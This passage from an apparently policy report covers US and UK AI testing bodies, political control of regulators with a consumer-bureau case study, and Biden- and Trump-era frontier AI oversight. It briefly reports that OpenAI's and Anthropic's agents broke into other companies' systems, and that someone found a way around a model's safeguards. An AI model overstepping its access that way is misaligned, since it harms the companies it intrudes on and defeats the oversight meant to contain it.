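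The difference shows up in the results. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic listed no findings from CAISI in the 2026 documents where they listed UK AISI's. This comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to include and the center may have shared its findings privately. But outsiders can't check that, and CAISI's public reports might have settled it.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence" center

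The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under that year's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Its early leaders included Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The institute launched a consortium of more than 200 members, including universities, unions and nonprofits, and agreed to work with its British counterpart, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* (April 2024). In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

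In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models, write voluntary guidelines and make agreements with companies. However, the center renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect the new administration's priorities.

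In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, and the White House removed him four days later. It acted after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

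On May 5 the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A week later the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. After Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, but internal testing continued.

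The halt may not have been total. In late November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

Fall resigned in July, three months into the job. A Commerce Department official said that he had always been an interim appointee and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November AP found that the post still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was running both the center and the institute. By then the administration had renamed the center again, this time after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

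In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISI into statute and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's budget. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Neither the bill nor the rest of that summer's package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Putting the center into statute would not by itself stop a president from dismissing its director or delaying its reports.

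### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA. A month later two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Critics think the center is losing its independence. They worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the tech industry, and that its decisions on cybersecurity or bioweapons could become political. An informal reporting line also leaves outsiders little to examine. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit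 that had sued for them.

Supporters reply that the center had little influence in the Commerce Department. It tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model with export controls, but Transformer found that its evaluation seemed to have had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others with access to the president fought over the decision among themselves. In July the White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The move might also bring the center more money.

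Britain shows that testers can work close to the head of government and still publish. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, and the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Closeness matters less than who decides whether a report comes out, and whether staff who deliver unwelcome results keep their jobs. On publication, the American evidence favors the critics, because White House officials had already stopped the center's reports before they brought it closer to them. There is no public sign yet of the extra money or influence. The supporters' case will look much stronger if the center starts publishing again and its tests begin to change release decisions.

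### UK AISI under two governing parties

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, announced UK AISI in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders. Labour, a left-of-center party, won the general election in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the new government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Trump's administration dropped "safety" from the name of its US counterpart four months later, which suggests that the names are a poor guide to either body's future.

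The Labour government kept funding the institute, giving it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million in October 2026. The same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Governments of both parties have paid for the same core work, in which experts attack models and tell the companies what they find.

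Leadership seems to be part of the reason the American body fared much worse than the British one. White House officials removed Burns and stopped the reports, and another president might have done neither. But two cases are too few, and the countries differ in too many ways, to isolate the effect of leadership.

The British change of party was also a weak test, because Conservatives and Labour both wanted a well-funded testing institute. UK AISI has no regulatory powers to protect it, and a hostile prime minister might do it a lot of damage. In the United States, the work changed far less in Trump's first year than in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Any president might have tightened control over a testing center once models could carry out serious cyberattacks. But a president without a feud with Anthropic would probably have had no reason to remove Burns.

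### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery. For example, testers who depend on voluntary access might find a flaw a week before a launch, and the company might ask them to keep it private. If they publish it, the company may not share its next model, whereas staying quiet preserves their access and lets them help fix more flaws later. Staying quiet might be the right decision each time, but after enough such decisions the overseer is working mainly for the developer.

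Hiring creates a similar pressure, because testers often come from AI companies, may own shares in them and may hope to go back. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution from new shares, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million. An official who kept such a stake would lose a lot of money if a harsh report damaged the company.

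The evidence of capture in AI oversight is all circumstantial. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to turn the US AI Safety Institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, treat the renaming that June as a move toward what OpenAI and investors wanted. They also analyzed 10,068 public comments on Trump's AI plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on responsible AI and the public interest, while 41% of Big Tech's submissions favored faster development. This shows that the industry and civil society disagreed, but not that the industry's comments caused the renaming. The institute was already the industry's main point of contact before it was renamed.

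Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argues that the new mission pushed out academics and civil society groups, but traces the problem back to Biden. At the institute's first workshop, in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security. The interests of outside groups could therefore get less attention under either party.

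NDTV names two models that CAISI has publicly assessed in 2026, and both are Chinese. This choice could reflect favoritism toward American companies or rivalry with China. It could also reflect easier access, since anyone can download and test those two models without permission, whereas American developers often have to agree to share theirs. An overseer that depends on such agreement would end up harder on foreign companies even if all its staff were impartial.

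OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government is contributing £165 million. Researchers who rely on free access to a company's models may hesitate to offend that company. But UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including those of companies that cooperate with it, which is evidence against capture so far.

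In the United States, politicians seem to have had more control over the testers than developers did. OpenAI wanted the administration to preserve CAISI's power and give it more money, but the White House still halted CAISI's reports, so at least one large developer did not get its way. OpenAI's motives may have been selfish, since a strong tester can give a company a government-backed assurance to show its customers.

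A legal right of access would do the most to reduce the risk of capture, because a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withholding its next model. The AI Office has this right, but the EU still waited months for Mythos. Conflict-of-interest rules would also help. They could require staff to sell their shares in developers, as Hogarth did, and to stay off tests of a former employer's models for a year or two. A ban on hiring from industry would go too far, since it would have excluded Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, as well as Burns. The White House's removal of Burns was a poor substitute for a general rule, because Christiano kept his job.

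CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission of economic growth can conflict with delaying an unsafe product. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department for that reason, according to Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees parts of American finance. Such a body might be able to pay testers market salaries, but if the money came from the companies whose models it tested, it would depend on them even more than CAISI and UK AISI do.

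Regular publication would make capture easier to notice. An overseer could commit to reporting on every major release within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Reporters or legislators could then notice a missing report and ask who had stopped it. Officials halted CAISI's reports in June, and Congress began asking why in August.

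## By what means do elected leaders change what a regulator does?

White House officials stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026 by telling its staff not to publish them. A regulator with binding rules, its own budget and cases in court is harder to redirect. A US president can do it in six ways, sometimes with help from Congress.

| Lever | How fast it works | How easily a successor can reverse it |
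|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Days for an acting head, often many months for one who needs Senate approval | Easily, unless the law protects the official from removal |
| Budget | Months, because Congress usually has to pass a law | With difficulty, because it takes another law |
| Enforcement priorities | Days | Easily for new cases, but old ones may have expired |
| Positions in court | Days or weeks | Easily for legal arguments, sometimes not at all for dropped cases |
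| Review of draft rules | Weeks for a draft, a year or more for a rule already in force | Easily for the review itself, slowly for any rule repealed in the meantime |
| Reorganization | Weeks to announce, sometimes years to get through the courts | Slowly, because experienced staff have left |

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used nearly all of these means on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010 to regulate products such as mortgages and student loans. The CFPB has far more legal power than any US federal AI overseer, so its experience gives some idea of how well a statute protects a regulator.

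### The levers at work in the consumer bureau

**Appointments** matter most because whoever runs an agency controls most of the other ways to change what it does. Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, was acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) until August 1, 2026. Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, then replaced him (Berry, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, 2026). Installing a permanent director takes longer. Almost 20 months into Trump's term, a Senate committee voted 13–11 along party lines to advance Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive whom Democrats considered too close to the industry (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). A later president can replace an acting head at once. Replacing permanent officials also became easier in June 2026, when the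 Supreme Court let Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (The New Republic, *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*, 2026).

Congress had shielded the CFPB's **budget** from annual votes by funding it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A July 2025 law cut the cap on that funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labor costs, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

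The administration then tried a faster route. In November 2025 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the bureau could draw only on the central bank's profits, of which there were none, and Vought declined to request more money. Three federal district courts have since rejected that reading, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). The new law will be harder to undo than the legal opinion, because Trump could veto a bill restoring the money even though Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026.

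**Enforcement priorities** changed within weeks of the inauguration, and officials issued stop-work orders. They closed 83% of the examinations in progress and dropped 57% of enforcement cases, according to a second GAO report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026). The bureau has opened one new enforcement case under the new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years.

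The bureau's leaders say they are reducing the burden on companies and respecting the limits of their authority. They prefer to settle problems by negotiation. Talks with Bilt, a rent-rewards company, secured more than $250,000 for over 2,000 customers without a long investigation, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). But officials also released Navy Federal Credit Union from an order to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees, according to *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026) in Popular Information, a newsletter critical of the administration.

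A new director can announce different priorities in a day, but by then witnesses may have forgotten what happened and the legal deadline for bringing a case may have passed.

**Positions in court** can be even harder to reverse. In February 2025 the bureau dropped a lawsuit it had filed six weeks earlier, which alleged that Capital One had misled savers and avoided paying them more than $2 billion. If an agency drops a case "with prejudice", it cannot bring the same claim again.

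**Review of draft rules** lets the White House influence rules before agencies publish them. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies to send proposed and final rules to the White House budget office, which reviewed 2,523 of them in 1991. The U.S. government's *Regulatory Program of the United States Government* notes that the order guided officials only within the discretion that statutes gave them. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993, but he and every president since have kept some form of review.

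Review can delay or weaken a new rule, but removing an existing one takes another full rulemaking. The CFPB completed two such changes in its January–June 2026 reporting period. One ended its policy of treating a lending practice as discriminatory because of its effects alone. A president who disagreed would have to repeat the whole process.

The administration has had the least success in court with **reorganization**. Its latest plan would leave the CFPB with 556 employees, about half of its July 2026 staff. An appeals panel sided with the administration on layoffs in August 2025, but the full court threw out that ruling in December. In June 2026 the appeals court declined to approve a new plan immediately, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. A judge then approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that froze mass layoffs until the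 Senate confirms a director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

Even so, the bureau's staff fell 39%, from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, as people retired or left voluntarily. This happened without the mass layoffs that the lawsuits were about. A court that forbids an agency to dismiss its examiners can't stop them from choosing to leave.

### Three theories of who controls an agency

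Political scientists often describe a legislature as a principal, like an employer, and an agency as its agent. The agent knows more about the work and may have different aims, and legislators have little time to supervise it. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators can do much of this supervision through procedures. A statute can specify whom an agency must consult, what evidence it must gather and when it must explain itself. Groups that the legislators wanted to help can then object before the agency makes a final decision, which tilts its later choices in their favor. Political scientists call this "deck-stacking". In *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), they argue that the same procedures also shape the choices of courts and future elected officials.

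At least one test went against the theory. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how a federal agency handled public comments on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. The agency was more responsive to physicians who expected lower fees than to the people the reform was supposed to benefit. A right to comment may therefore help whoever has the most to lose, whatever the legislators intended. The article covers only one reform and cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

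Terry Moe was more pessimistic in a 1989 essay. A coalition that passes a law knows it will lose power one day, so it binds the agency with detailed rules that its successors cannot easily change. Opponents who cannot block the law demand features that make the agency slower or weaker. The agency ends up with a design that nobody would choose if they simply wanted it to work.

Supporters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) protected its funding from annual votes in Congress, but its opponents cut the ceiling on that funding in 2025, when they controlled Congress and the presidency.

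Some agencies resist political control anyway. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter argued that officials in the Post Office and the Agriculture Department won freedom of action a century ago by building a reputation for useful work that nobody else could do, and by gaining supporters in both parties. Politicians then found it politically damaging to overrule them. The Food and Drug Administration gained a similar reputation after one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, when it was causing severe birth defects abroad. On this view, the CFPB was weak because it never won much support from Republicans.

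### The evidence from older regulators

*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) is the best-known study of these tools. It tracked the output of seven US agencies and tested whether it shifted when politicians used a particular tool in the late Carter and early Reagan years. Output shifted in all seven. Appointments had the most influence, and budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations had less.

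Reagan, a Republican, had campaigned on cutting regulation, so the change from Carter, a Democrat, was sharper than most. The study also measured what agencies did, not how companies behaved or how much harm people suffered.

An agency can also partly reverse changes that elected leaders impose. Wood's 1988 study examined the Environmental Protection Agency's monthly enforcement of clean-air rules from 1977 to 1985. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of student notes on the study, Reagan's measures reduced enforcement for a while, but the agency resisted.

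If appointments are the strongest means of changing what a regulator does, it matters how well appointees run things. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared 614 federal programs that the George W. Bush administration had graded from 0 to 100 on design, planning, management and results. After adjustment for differences such as program size and type, programs under political appointees scored five to six points lower than those under career officials, a gap similar to that between the 5th and 10th percentiles.

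Experience seems to be part of the reason. Career chiefs had held their posts for 38 months on average, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees, and about 71% of them had worked in the same bureau before, compared with 25% of the appointees. Programs whose chiefs served fixed terms, whether career or appointed, scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, though only 7% of programs had such a chief.

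The White House budget office helped assign these grades and had more reason to favor appointees than to mark them down. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when Lewis used broad categories such as "adequate" and "effective" instead of scores. Only about 7% of the programs were regulatory, so the result may be weak evidence about regulators.

Changes of president have had less effect on career staff. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied federal career records from 1988 to 2011. Agencies' workforces as a whole hardly changed, but in the first three years of an administration, political factors raised departures among senior career officials by an estimated 30.9% in some agencies, mostly where the agency's outlook clashed with the president's. For example, if 10 in 100 would have left anyway, about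 13 would leave.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found an even weaker party effect. Political appointees changed with the party in power, but the civil service showed no political cycle. The two studies are compatible, because there are too few senior managers to move the average for the civil service.

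These studies suggest that a new president changes an agency's direction quickly and its staff slowly, but the CFPB lost 39% of its employees in 18 months. The data in the two staffing studies end in 2011 and 2019, so they may understate what a determined administration can do now.

### What slows a new government down

The most important legal limit on such changes comes from a case about airbags. In 1977 the Carter administration required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. Reagan's appointees at NHTSA, the road safety agency, repealed the rule in 1981. They argued that nearly all manufacturers planned to use detachable automatic belts, and that drivers would unhook them.

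In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal highway safety agency had not adequately justified repealing its rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. If the problem was that people could detach the belts, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. An agency that repeals a rule has to justify the change with evidence and reasoning, much as it did when it adopted the rule. Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the agency had to consider airbags, but added that a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. In 1984 the Reagan administration issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection.

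The duty to give reasons is much weaker when an agency stops enforcing a rule instead of repealing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Under *State Farm*, the CFPB needs a defensible explanation to repeal a lending rule. But its leaders could leave the rule in place and stop looking for violations, and a consumer would have great difficulty challenging them.

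Courts do more to slow changes that break a specific statute. In 2026 a federal court in California ordered the Agriculture Department to stop spending money on a reorganization that, according to the plaintiffs, needed Congress's approval by law (Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks 'Blatantly Illegal' Trump Effort to Restructure USDA*). The order may not last, because the government may appeal and the funding law it relies on expires soon.

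Statutory deadlines also give people grounds to sue an agency that misses them, and a judge can order it to take the overdue step. But a deadline alone may not be enough, as NHTSA's overdue rules show.

Career staff slow change by knowing how the work is done and continuing to do it until someone stops them. Other enforcers can also take over work that a regulator drops. *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes private lawyers learning to bring the kinds of cases that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has abandoned. The firm expects the effects to last even if the bureau regains its old standing, which it thinks could happen in January 2029. But consumers can only bring such cases if a law gives them the right to sue.

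### What carries over to AI oversight

Appointments should matter in AI oversight as they do at other regulators, and may matter even more. CAISI has about 30 people, so a single director shapes most of its work. It had three directors in 2026, one of whom served only four days. If it lost the same share of its staff as the CFPB, about 12 people would leave, some of whom might be the only ones who knew how to run a particular test.

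Elected officials' freedom not to enforce a law probably extends to AI laws too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both rely on the state attorney general to sue. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and one who never brought a case would seldom have to explain why. The laws would remain in force, and developers might still publish their safety frameworks, but they would have less reason to follow them.

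The legal limits on reversing a regulator's work may not apply to CAISI. *State Farm* restricts the repeal of rules, but CAISI has no binding rules, no enforcement cases, and no legal duty to test each new model by a certain date. A president could end its testing program by letting its agreements with developers lapse. Someone might sue, but it is hard to see which law they could claim the president had broken.

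Lewis's finding about career officials may not hold for AI either. Career chiefs seem to do better partly because they have spent years in the same bureau, and nobody has long experience of a center founded in 2023. An appointee who has just left an AI company may know more about testing models than anyone in the civil service. The appointee's advantage will probably shrink as testing bodies get older, if their staff stay.

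Carpenter's theory suggests that AI overseers could protect themselves by becoming known for good work. UK AISI has a better chance of this than CAISI, because it publishes some of its findings and has kept the support of two governing parties. CAISI cannot easily earn a public reputation while the White House stops it from publishing its assessments.

A lapse in oversight can also be harder to undo in AI than in banking. A new CFPB director can reopen some examinations and ask banks for records from the years when oversight lapsed. A president who restored AI testing after a four-year gap could test the next model, but copies of any untested model released for download during the gap would already be on computers around the world.

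## How did US federal oversight differ under Biden and Trump?

Congress passed no law written to oversee frontier AI between 2023 and December 2026, so Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both relied on executive orders, voluntary agreements and older laws meant for other purposes. Biden used one of those laws to require developers to report to the government. Trump ended that requirement on the day he returned to office. Less than 17 months later, his administration used another older law in a way that shut down Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days.

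### Biden's commitments and reporting duty

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House to test models before release, protect model weights and take other safety measures. More companies joined in September. Wang and colleagues later scored these commitments.

The executive order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023 went much further. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and also covers civil rights, privacy and jobs. Most of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. For example, Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests and the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

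Section 4.2 required companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The definition covered large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

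Biden's authority for these measures came from the Defense Production Act. A White House spokesperson said the mandate would be enforceable and apply to all future commercial models in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to say whether it planned a training run or cluster above the threshold in the next six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

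This was a light burden by the department's own estimate. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. At $150 an hour, roughly the rate for an employee who costs $300,000 a year, that is $750,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of 15 companies.

The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so Trump's officials could drop the draft. Repealing a final rule would have been a slow process.

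### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, in a list of cancellations titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He did not change the Defense Production Act, so his officials could have continued surveying developers. The 2023 commitments and the testing center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place.

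The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 called for removing regulations, considering states' AI rules when awarding federal money, and reviewing past actions of the Federal Trade Commission, according to a summary of AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The plan also required frontier models bought by the government to reflect "objective truth", as Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. Besides deregulation, AGORA lists research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), national security assessments of models, and biosecurity measures.

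Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress preempt those laws without creating any new regulatory body, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. At that point developers had no federal duty to report training runs, and the administration was trying to remove the duties that states had imposed.

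### Mythos Preview and the order Trump would not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded by calling an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. It also reports that federal agencies rushed to get access to the model, and that Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. On April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

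Within six weeks of the announcement, officials had drafted an order on frontier models and invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead from them. Trump told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites another explanation from Politico, that several chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies.

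The leaked draft was mild. It invited developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to their most capable models, and it already ruled out any mandatory license or approval. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* points out that no company would have had to submit anything, though Trump had called the draft a "blocker".

The main change in the revised order Trump signed on June 2 was a cut in the government's lead time from 90 days to 30. Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), those 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If partners get access before the public, the government would therefore have more than 30 days before public release. The order kept the clause against licensing.

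Trump's June order covers AI models only on the basis of their hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, whereas Biden's definition included biological weapons and loss of human control as well as cyberattacks. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes an objection to the secrecy, which is that most researchers at AI companies lack security clearances and so would not know whether the model they were training was covered.

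Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had put innovation first. CSIS expected little practical difference, because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. CSIS seems right that the order changed little about what the companies had to do. But it brought the NSA, the Treasury and the Homeland Security Department into oversight, and it showed that a president who disliked AI regulation would accept a standing review process if a model alarmed enough of his officials.

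### Eighteen days of export controls

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards that made it suitable for public use.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of its security concern.

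According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and others. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) reports that a source told Axios the government had approved Fable's release and then gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it. This is one side's account, and the government may have known something it did not share.

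The department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity (as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

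Bloomberg's reporters called the directive the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and noted doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The directive came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. The two don't formally conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the powers in its own section of the order, and the department relied on export law. For Anthropic, the directive had much the same effect as a license requirement, but with no published criteria for getting a license.

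### The framework, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary testing framework. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In November the administration was still withholding key documents about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests are demanding or what happens when a model does badly on them.

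By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. On September 29, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement he described as "almost like a constitution". The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

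The accord's four layers are internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The internal controls are the most specific. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, during training and use, and keep the models from hacking other systems. The internal team has to fix the problems it finds, and the board committee receives reports from that team and the auditor.

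None of the four layers involves reporting to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which might become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On October 4, 2026, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around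 the beginning of February 2027. Trump told it to keep America in the lead. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The companies agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met members of the force on December 3. Besides hiring auditors, they agreed to form their internal teams and announce a process for internal controls by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and CNA reports that each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to know whether the companies will comply.

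### What changed, what continued and what neither had

| Function | What changed under Trump | What continued | What neither administration had |
|---|---|---|---|
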